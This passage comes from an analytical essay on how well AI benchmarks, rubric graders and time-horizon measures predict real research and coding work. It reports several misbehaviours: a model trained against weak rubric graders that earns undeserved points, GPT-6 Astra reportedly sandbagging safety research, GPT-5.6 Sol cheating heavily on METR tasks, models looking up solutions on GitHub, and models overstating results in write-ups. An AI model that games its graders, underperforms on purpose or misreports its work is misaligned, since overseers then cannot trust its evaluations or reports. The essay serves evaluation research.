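| Gemma-4-31B-IT, before training | 23.8 | 42.0 | 58.6 |
| KMed-31B, after training | 51.5 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3 | 69.2 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1 | 49.3 | 71.3 |

The rubrics and the grader were both new, so KMed-31B cannot have improved merely by learning the quirks of its training grader. It also did not lose medical knowledge, as its scores on four multiple-choice tests fell by at most 0.16 points. But the rubric scores are not adjusted for length, and the team notes that longer answers tend to meet more criteria. The small model also beats Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Hard but trails it by 10 points on HealthBench Professional, so it may have learned to satisfy one style of rubric better than it learned to advise patients.

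Testing that possibility requires more than rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o mini) or a much stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models then rechecked the grading.

With the weak grader, the model increasingly earned points it did not deserve. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of the points the grader newly awarded early in medical training, and 65% by the end. The HealthBench score rose at first, then lost a quarter of its gain while the training reward kept rising. The weak grader often gave full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited answers for things they never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. With the strong grader, the panel rejected between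 15% and 21% of new medical points, and this share did not grow.

Better grading did not solve the problem of missing criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

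The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. A model can satisfy most of such a rubric by writing more. Current graders penalize padding, which might explain some of the panel's preference for the original answers. However, the trained model's answers also contained more incorrect claims, which patients have good reason to care about.

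The two studies are compatible. KMed-31B probably covers more of what physicians want in an answer, but its team graded open-ended answers only with rubrics, which could miss the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found. If physicians compared answers from before and after training without knowing which were which, the results would be much stronger evidence.

Researchers have also proposed changes to training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that the model cannot keep optimising for the same criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) is designed to repair faults in a rubric before training begins. Neither change removes the need for an independent measure of quality.

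### When the grader knows less than the model

Mahmoud and colleagues could detect undeserved points because their panel was much stronger than the weak grader, but no stronger panel exists when the work comes from the best available model.

Weak graders make systematic errors, which do not cancel out. On the medical questions, the weakest grader that Mahmoud and colleagues considered wrongly accepted 37% of all criteria and wrongly rejected only 1%. Training can exploit this leniency, and without a better grader the result would look like steady progress. But the problem does not necessarily get worse as soon as the model improves. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader experiment with models two times and nearly five times as large, the share of undeserved points grew by about the same amount as with the original model. All three models were far less capable than today's best,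 so the result is only weak evidence about what happens when the gap in knowledge between model and grader is large.

PaperBench partly solves this problem by having each paper's author put expert knowledge into the rubric. A grader who could never have done the research can still check whether a log contains a particular result. Running the code also matters, since o1's scores on the full benchmark had a correlation of just 0.48 with its scores on a cheaper version in which the grader only reads the code. But the rubric depends on an author who already knows what success looks like, so nobody can write an equally detailed one for a research idea whose value is still unknown.

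Developers can also look for warning signs in the model being trained. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the model the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training without a stronger grader. It cannot reveal important criteria missing from the rubric.

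A low score on hard-to-grade work does not necessarily mean low ability. According to Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that the model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. It completed about 10% of hidden rubric items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

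## Checking test scores against real work

Experts and rubrics can assess a finished piece of work, but anyone choosing a model for a job also wants to know whether its test score predicts how well it will do that job. The most direct check is to compare scores with the same models' results on real work. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a benchmark and succeed at 20%, 30% and 40% of a company's tasks. This is a level gap, and anyone who knows about it can predict the next model's success rate well by halving its score. If the models had instead succeeded at 20%, 22% and 24%, no single ratio would convert their scores into success rates.

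### Code that passes its tests

Software is convenient for this comparison because the same code can be tested automatically and reviewed by a person who decides whether to use it. In open-source projects, that person is a maintainer, who either merges a proposed change or asks for corrections.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. METR scored the model's code with tests that the model could not see, which the maintainers had written for their own solutions. The code passed 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. The model's time horizon of about an hour would predict roughly 43% on tasks of this length, so by the usual standard it did about as well as expected.

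METR's researchers then read 15 of the solutions and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. Missing tests and poor documentation were about as common among the solutions that failed, so passing was a weak indicator of the quality of the rest of the work. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the average task had taken a maintainer.

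Four solutions are too few to give a reliable rate. Even if half of all passing solutions were good enough to merge, four bad ones in a row would turn up about 6% of the time. The two projects also have strict standards, and the reviewers were not the maintainers.

For a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) They reviewed 296 changes by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. Maintainers' decisions are evidently noisy, and METR used the 68% to adjust for this.

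On average, the models' code passed the automatic tests on about 56% of tasks, but the maintainers would have merged it on only about 21%. Dividing the 21% by 0.68 raises it to a little over 30%. METR's adjusted gap is 24 percentage points (standard error 2.7), so maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI work by chance as often as they reject good human work. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would bias the comparison against the models.

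The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed: it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, it broke something elsewhere, or it did not fix the problem. Later Claude models improved partly by making mistakes that were less serious. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many solutions went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models of its time.

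METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. Each model submitted its code once, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to comments and try again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current models.

Forecasters would most like to know whether the gap is growing, and METR has what it considers weak evidence that it is. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores (standard error 5.5). The difference falls to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) among models that were the best available when released, and it reverses in one of the three projects.

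Even the full 9.6 points would not show a rate gap. Test scores rose from about 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 15 months later. If maintainers had accepted 57% of the passing solutions throughout, their acceptance rate would have risen by about 20 points while test scores rose by about 35, a difference of around 12 points a year. METR's data therefore fit a level gap at least as well as they fit a widening one.

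### What agents do inside AI companies

The maintainers judged work that METR had commissioned for a study. In 2026 OpenAI began to publish data on the tasks that its own research staff give to coding agents, which are AI models that can write and run programs over many steps. For *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July.

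The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable, but it favours work that is easy to judge, as a benchmark's filters do. It could also change the success rate substantially. If 30% of tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded at 46% of the others, the success rate across all tasks could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

Over the preceding six months, researchers had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. Counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate for these tasks by more than half.

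OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which followed in November, did count only unaided work. The table shows its estimates for tasks of two lengths.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success varies so much by type of work that a change in the mix of tasks can have a large effect. OpenAI gives figures for three types, and the Russian technology site iXBT adds two more in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

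| Type of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models (inference code) | 25% |

Suppose that researchers delegated only monitoring and inference code, and that agents got no better at either. If monitoring rose from 10% to 40% of the delegated tasks, the overall success rate would rise from about 30% to 47%. That would be a drastic change in working habits, so a shift in tasks is unlikely to explain all of the real increase. A shift toward harder tasks could also make progress look slower than it was. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time.

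Success rates don't simply rise with how easy the work is to check. Inference code is fairly easy to test, since it has to run correctly and fast, yet it has the lowest success rate. The rates were much higher for communication (69%) and analysis (58%), according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. One explanation is that checkable work can still be very hard. Another is that a flaw in a written summary is easier to miss than a crash, so the classifier may count mediocre summaries as successes. The tasks may also differ in length, and the published rates by type don't adjust for that.

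These data contain little direct evidence about research judgement, because very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Some researchers said that the agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that needed close checking before anyone ran it on a larger scale, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports.

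Google published a similar chart with its release of Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), Ramez Naam estimates that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long. The chart covers only one period, so it cannot show how fast that length is growing.

### Naam's argument that benchmarks exaggerate

Naam, a technology writer, compares these internal data with what benchmarks predict. He calculates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. He estimates the benchmark horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks, using the rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with every five points. His benchmark estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam adds that the gap is widening,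 because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

The ratios imply benchmark horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, both extrapolated from the index. The highest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. If the index overstated later models' horizons by a factor of two, both ratios would halve.

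The choice of success rate has an even larger effect. One can fit METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, placing each group of tasks at the geometric mean of the ends of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The estimate is rough because two points determine each curve exactly and the 80% horizon lies far outside the range between them.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's data | March | October | Growth |
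|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon on METR's tasks was about four times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for newer models, Naam's nine-hour horizon at 80% corresponds to about 35 hours at 50%. That is about 16 times the 2.2 hours in OpenAI's data, so the gap at 50% is half as large as the one Naam reports.

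Ambiguous requests help explain why the 80% horizon is so short. Suppose that 15% of requests are impossible to satisfy, perhaps because the researcher left out a file or changed their mind. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On a logistic curve with β = 1, that makes the 80% horizon a quarter as long, while the 50% horizon falls by only 30%. If 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon above zero. OpenAI's classifier would have a similar effect whenever it recorded a success as a failure.

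Naam's allowance is meant to remove such cases from the OpenAI figure, and he finds that uncertainty about its size does not change his overall conclusions. He has good reason not to remove too many, because real requests are often vague, and a capable colleague would notice the missing file or ask what the researcher meant. An agent that guesses wrongly has failed at part of the job. A fair correction would exclude requests that no person could have satisfied and keep those that a person could have completed after asking a good question, but the published data do not separate the two.

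The task lengths may also describe different people's time. METR bases its lengths on people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in the small comparison by Kwa and colleagues. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experienced researchers, 16 minutes of their time might equal 1.3 to 4.8 hours for a contractor new to the project, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to between 2-fold and 7-fold. However, OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take. If it means any skilled person, this correction doesn't apply.

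Naam acknowledges this problem, puts the difference at up to tenfold, and replies that the gaps he found are much larger. That is true at 80% success, but at 50% a tenfold allowance would reduce the gap from 16-fold to less than twofold. Most of the gap in level may therefore come from differences in definition. Even so, Naam is right about how people should read the benchmark. A manager who hears that a model has a nine-hour horizon will probably think of nine hours of an employee's work, which on these figures would be a serious overestimate.

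Task selection also differs, because METR picks a set in advance and runs every model on all of it, while OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. They may delegate work they expect an agent to do well, which would raise the success rate. They may also step in to save time when an agent would eventually have finished alone, which would lower the rate. Company data can also include sessions with cheaper or older models, whereas a benchmark chart usually follows the best one.

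Different sets of tasks can give very different horizons. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceived screens poorly. Judging by the 25% for inference code, a company's work might also include many tasks that agents do badly for equally specific reasons. A ratio of 33 between the horizons on METR's tasks and OpenAI's would then reflect a different mix of work as well as the messiness of real conditions.

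The claim that the gap is widening matters more for forecasts, because a constant 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that benchmark horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they would grow almost fourfold in seven months. On the rough calculation above, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold between March and October, so the gap at 80% would have tripled. Its 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, so the gap at 50% would have grown by about half.

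Both results support Naam's claim that real work is improving more slowly, but they differ greatly on how much more slowly. The 50% figure is safer because it is close to the success rates OpenAI measured and depends less on impossible requests. It still cannot show whether agents improved more slowly or researchers gave them harder work. A company could find out by saving a few hundred real requests and giving the same ones to each new model.

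An agent with a short reliable horizon can still be useful. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in an internal survey would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. Researchers can check an agent's work, restart it, and run several agents at once, so they can benefit from one that often fails. Naam's figures therefore don't imply that agents have low usefulness. But usefulness under these conditions doesn't support forecasts that assume agents can do long research tasks without supervision.

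### When the checkable score is wrong

The comparison so far assumes that a benchmark score at least measures success on the benchmark's own tasks. SWE-bench Verified shows that this assumption can fail. People screened its tasks for quality before release, and Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that 5% to 10% of them were flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI published a less favourable audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned.

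That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit concentrated on difficult tasks, so the rest of the benchmark probably has a smaller share of flawed ones, but difficult tasks are the ones that separate the best models. If the flawed tasks can't be solved without cheating, a model that doesn't cheat could score no more than about 84%, and score differences near that limit would be a poor measure of skill.

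A model can get past such a limit if it was trained on the answers. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, so the original fixes are on the internet and can easily end up in training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem for at least some tasks. A model that has memorised the fix will also have memorised the function name that the description left out, so the flaws favour models trained on the solutions.

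Models can also look up answers during a test. In METR's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes found the human solution on GitHub, where the projects keep their code, and METR discarded those runs. Keeping the solutions secret solves only part of the problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR has published the topics of its tasks, so a developer could raise a model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

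Cheating caused the most dramatic failure of this kind. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in the task. R&D World gives the three 50% horizons METR calculated.

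| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (95% interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, which suits a client who wants the work done properly. But this understates the model's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solving a problem that it avoided. Leaving the attempts out removes the data that the estimate most depends on, because the model cheated on several of the longest tasks. METR had few long tasks to begin with. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

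The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the choice of scoring rule changes the result by as much as 16 months of progress. The Decoder also reports that METR had other evidence about the model and did not believe it was far ahead of its rivals. A forecaster who saw only the scores could have concluded either that progress had stalled or that it had suddenly accelerated.

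## Judging whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to judgement

Suppose METR found that a new model could complete software tasks twice as long as its predecessor could, with no cheating and no faulty tasks. Researchers disagree about how much this gain would carry over to tasks that need judgement, such as choosing between two research proposals. Most of their answers resemble one of three views.

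### Three views of carry-over

On the shared-ability view, one general ability underlies performance on almost every task, so judgement improves along with everything else, perhaps after a delay. Early language models are a good precedent. Developers trained them only to predict the next word of ordinary text, yet larger models also became better at summarising documents and drawing inferences, as Kearns recounts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025). Reinforcement learning might have the same effect once developers apply it to a wide enough range of tasks.

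Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) treats carry-over from checkable tasks to judgement as a real possibility, without endorsing it, and gives two signs of flexible reasoning. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably never trained them on. On MirrorCode, a benchmark of writing large software packages from scratch, models do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. But a program can check the answers in both cases, so these results only show carry-over from some checkable tasks to others.

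Ryan Greenblatt argues for the separate-progress view in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026). By taste and judgement, Greenblatt means making good decisions in cases that are not straightforward. Greenblatt says models are bad at this in many fields and are improving at it much more slowly than at working as agents. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that models get their judgement mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. In this explanation, reinforcement learning can add judgement in the field where developers apply it, but little of that transfers to other fields.

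Greenblatt guesses that pretraining progresses two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If horizons on checkable tasks double every 3.6 months, and judgement improves only at the pace of pretraining, the horizon for work that depends on judgement would double every 7 to 11 months. The ratio between the two horizons would then grow three- to fivefold in a year. Greenblatt expected pretraining to advance unusually fast in 2026, which would narrow the difference between the two rates.

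According to the missing-signal view, judgement looks stuck only because developers have not yet found a good way to reward it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that whether a task looks unverifiable may depend as much on what current models are good at as on the task itself. For example, no program could reward good medical advice to a worried patient until models could compare the reply with a rubric, and developers now train on such rewards. Researchers have also trained models to predict which papers will gain citations. If similar signals work for other kinds of judgement, slow progress could suddenly speed up.

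The three views make different predictions.

| What a researcher could examine | Shared ability | Separate progress | Missing signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models of the same age, one better at checkable tasks | The better one also has better judgement | Little difference in judgement | Little difference in judgement |
| Judgement over several years | Follows checkable skills at a steady delay | Falls further and further behind | Changes little, then rises fast once training on it begins |
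| Training on a judgement signal in one field | Adds little to what the model would learn anyway | Helps mainly in that field | Helps a great deal |

These views could each be partly right. Greenblatt accepts that training on a field improves judgement in that field, so the disagreement with the missing-signal view is mostly about how many fields will ever have a good enough training signal.

### How one dimension comes out of many benchmarks

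Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is the main statistical evidence for a shared ability. Factor analysis is the standard way to study such patterns. It goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the rest, and proposed a general factor to explain why.

With a single factor, the model for AI benchmarks is

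z = λg + e

Here z is a model's score on one benchmark, measured in standard deviations from the average. The model's general ability, g, is the same for every benchmark. The loading, λ, is how strongly the score on that benchmark depends on g, and e covers both luck and any skill that only this benchmark requires. If the e terms are independent of g and of one another, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings.

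Researchers cannot observe g, but they can work backwards from the correlations. Suppose scores in mathematics and programming have a correlation of 0.72, mathematics and science 0.63, and programming and science 0.56. The square of the mathematics loading is then

0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

so the loading is 0.9, and the general factor accounts for 81% of the variation in mathematics scores. The loadings for programming and science come out at 0.8 and 0.7. Three benchmarks cannot test whether one factor is enough, because three loadings can reproduce these three correlations exactly. Ten benchmarks have 45 correlations and only ten loadings, so a single factor can fit badly, and researchers may need to add others.

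The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses a close relative of this method. It gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and chooses the values that best reproduce the published scores through the formula

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The index can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they did take. But C is the only property of a model that the formula uses, so two models with the same C get the same predicted score on any given benchmark. The index assumes from the start that capability has one dimension. It works well because benchmark scores are highly correlated, even across subjects that seem unrelated.

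Epoch AI offers two explanations for that correlation. There may be a general factor, comparable to IQ in people, and one candidate is the length of text over which a model can keep reasoning coherently. Alternatively, AI companies may obtain separate training data for many fields so that each new model improves in all of them.

These explanations have opposite implications for judgement. If a company buys better data for mathematics, programming and law before every release, all three scores will rise together even if the data for each subject helps only with that subject. An ability the company bought no data for would not improve. The correlation between the three scores would look the same under either explanation.

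### What the correlation leaves open

Almost every measure of AI has risen with time, and any two rising quantities are correlated. Kearns uses Epoch's data to show that the computing power used to train language models has grown about tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017. This growth could improve two abilities at very different rates and still leave them highly correlated.

Suppose developers release models evenly over three years. Scores for checkable skills rise by 10 points a year and scores for judgement by 2, for unrelated reasons. Individual models also differ from these trends, by a standard deviation of 3 points for checkable skills and 1 point for judgement, and the two differences are independent. Release dates spread evenly over three years have a variance of 0.75, so the correlation is

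r = (10 × 2 × 0.75) / √((10² × 0.75 + 3²) × (2² × 0.75 + 1²)) ≈ 0.82

Checkable tasks and judgement share no ability in this example, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.82, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that they do. Among models released in the same month, the correlation would be zero. The correlation is also high even though judgement improves at a fifth of the speed, so a forecaster has to look at the slopes to learn about the rate of improvement.

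Kearns found this kind of problem in results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, including the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. Ordinary factor analysis extracted a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model size. Psychologists rarely face this difficulty because people have no equivalent of a parameter count. Observational scaling laws, another approach, condense benchmark scores into a few capability estimates and use those to predict scores on new tasks. Kearns found that the main estimate was again a proxy for size. The method also did not account for measurement error, so it fitted the quirks of particular benchmarks.

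Kearns combined the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences a set of capabilities and the capabilities influence the scores, with some error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the capability estimates predicted results on held-out benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

This weakens the general factor as evidence of carry-over from reinforcement learning. Making a model larger may well improve many abilities at once, as the shared-ability view predicts. But a company can also train a model for longer on programming problems without making it larger. Much recent progress on checkable tasks has come from this kind of training, and a forecaster cannot use a factor that mostly reflects size to predict whether it would also improve judgement.

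A more basic limitation is that no statistical method can measure an ability that none of the tests require. If an index combines 30 checkable benchmarks and one test of judgement, it will mostly summarise the 30, and a poor fit on the remaining test will hardly affect it. Epoch AI notes that the logarithm of METR's time horizon was highly correlated with the ECI until models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure. This correlation is good evidence that both measure something real, but both rely mainly on tasks that a program can score. Newer models do no better than older ones on TASTE, one of the few tests that require research judgement.

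Trends in different fields are more informative than the correlation. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three measures showed faster progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers had deliberately targeted. A fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It tests machine learning on unusual problems, and models take it without external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not emphasised. The benefits of training therefore seem to have stayed close to the tasks that developers trained on. This is weak evidence that abilities progress separately, because WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could easily go undetected.

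METR found more support for a shared ability when it compared time horizons across several fields. The horizons were at very different levels but grew at similar exponential rates, which is the pattern of a level gap. However, the similar growth could also have come from developers training models in all of those fields at once, and the comparison again depended on tasks with scorable answers.

### What a model gains from checking its own work

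Greenblatt's argument for separate progress depends on why models do so well on checkable tasks, and focuses on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026 the 50% horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years, if the model could spend about as much as a person would cost. That was roughly 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, while Greenblatt had expected about four times.

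An agent can write tests for its own program, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat. If it makes a bad decision, the tests will probably reveal the problem, so the mistake wastes some time instead of ruining the project. When a task is checkable, developers can reward good solutions during training, and the model can also keep correcting itself while it works.

Some tasks have only the first of these advantages. For example, a developer might hold an answer key that the model cannot see, so the model can learn from rewards but can't test an answer before giving it. Greenblatt thinks models do far worse on these tasks than on tasks they can check themselves, and only somewhat worse still on tasks that nobody can check easily.

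If that is right, both of the other views have a problem. Much of the growth in horizons on easily checked software would come from the chance to keep trying, which need not make a model any better at deciding when it has only one chance. A new training signal for judgement would remove only the smaller of the two disadvantages, because a model trained on thousands of past funding decisions would still be unable to test its next one.

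Greenblatt tried the same agent system on several kinds of project.

| Project | Amount of useful work, in human time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two large software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years | About 3 to 12 months | Poor priorities, low code quality and stopping too early |
| Improving an already well-optimised result in AI research | A few days to just over a week | Finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue |
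| Small, fairly well-specified AI safety projects | A day to a few weeks at a time | Poor choices, and mistaking bad results for good ones |

On the software projects, the agents could make up for bad priorities by continuing to work. On the safety projects, Greenblatt often made up for them by having the agents do everything more thoroughly, including work of little value. The AI research task was also easy to check, so something else must have made it hard. Greenblatt treats a task's need for new ideas as separate from how easy it is to check. A forecaster who sorted tasks only by how easily a program can score them would have been surprised that this one was hard.

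These comparisons favour the view that progress on checkable tasks is separate from progress on judgement, but they are one person's estimates from informal trials with models now several generations old. The length of the software tasks may also be misleading. On the Alignment Forum's copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a commenter argued that models do well on these projects partly because the work is easy to divide and delegate, so the real horizon might be a few days or a week. METR makes a similar distinction in its definition, which counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If large software projects are partly like this, Greenblatt's ratio of 20 overstates how much better models are at checkable work.

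### METR's November 2026 update

METR tested both checkable skills and judgement in its November 2026 update. Since May, it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its old tasks, so it needed new ones. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks with checkable answers, as well as open-ended tasks relevant to automating AI research.

On the checkable tasks, the best public models reached a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours, and METR estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025, so the rise to 27 hours is about 4.8 doublings in some 20 months, or roughly one every four months. This is slightly slower than METR's estimate, but the old and new models were tested on different sets of tasks, so the difference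 may have little to do with the models.

The earlier trend is robust to at least one kind of error. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including tasks that no one completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time, and it did not address whether METR chose representative tasks.

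Results on the open-ended tasks were less encouraging. In one task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation takes a good deal of judgement, because the designer has to guess what future models will find difficult, notice how a model might exploit the scoring, and choose a question whose answer would matter to someone. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

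Newer models did, however, do better at evaluation design. Newsroom America reports that METR rated models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can be competent without being worth running, which may be why METR gave this rating but still found nothing useful.

These results suggest that judgement has improved at least somewhat, but they don't show whether its lag behind checkable skills is steady or growing. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold in a year. No comparable rate can be calculated for judgement, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" only place a model relative to a single standard, and moving from one to the other could take a large improvement or a small one. For philosophical arguments, the published comparison shows a level of performance but no trend. METR's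 Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The update therefore fits the shared-ability view if judgement lags by a year or two, and fits separate progress if evaluation design improved slowly. It is little help in assessing the missing-signal view, because nothing indicates that developers had trained these models specifically to design evaluations. The low level does rule out a shared-ability view with no delay, because models that match skilled people at coding should then have produced some evaluations that METR wanted to use.

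### Can agents do open-ended research?

Each of METR's open-ended tasks required a single product. Other researchers have given agents larger projects that require choosing an approach, running experiments and interpreting the results.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. These models already knew of the human method, so their results show skill at rebuilding a known idea more than at inventing one.

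This favours separate progress over a shared ability, since both models were excellent programmers. It also fits poorly with a simple version of the missing-signal view. A training method's results can be measured, so a signal existed, and the models could use it while they worked. But each measurement required an experiment that took a lot of compute. Developers can run a program's tests millions of times during reinforcement learning, but they can't run nearly as many training experiments. A defender of the missing-signal view could reasonably reply that the signal has to be accurate and also take little compute to obtain. The study covers only one invention, so a different target might have produced a much smaller gap.

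The overstated write-ups are evidence about a different part of research judgement, which is how well an agent evaluates its own results. An agent that finds a small gain and reports a large one has failed at this, and in a long project it might base several more experiments on a finding that was mostly noise.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally answered the questions rejected both results. This is what we would expect if engineering and research judgement improve separately. But with only two projects, agents that produced acceptable research half the time would still fail both in a quarter of such studies. These researchers might also have been hard to persuade that an approach different from their own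 was good.

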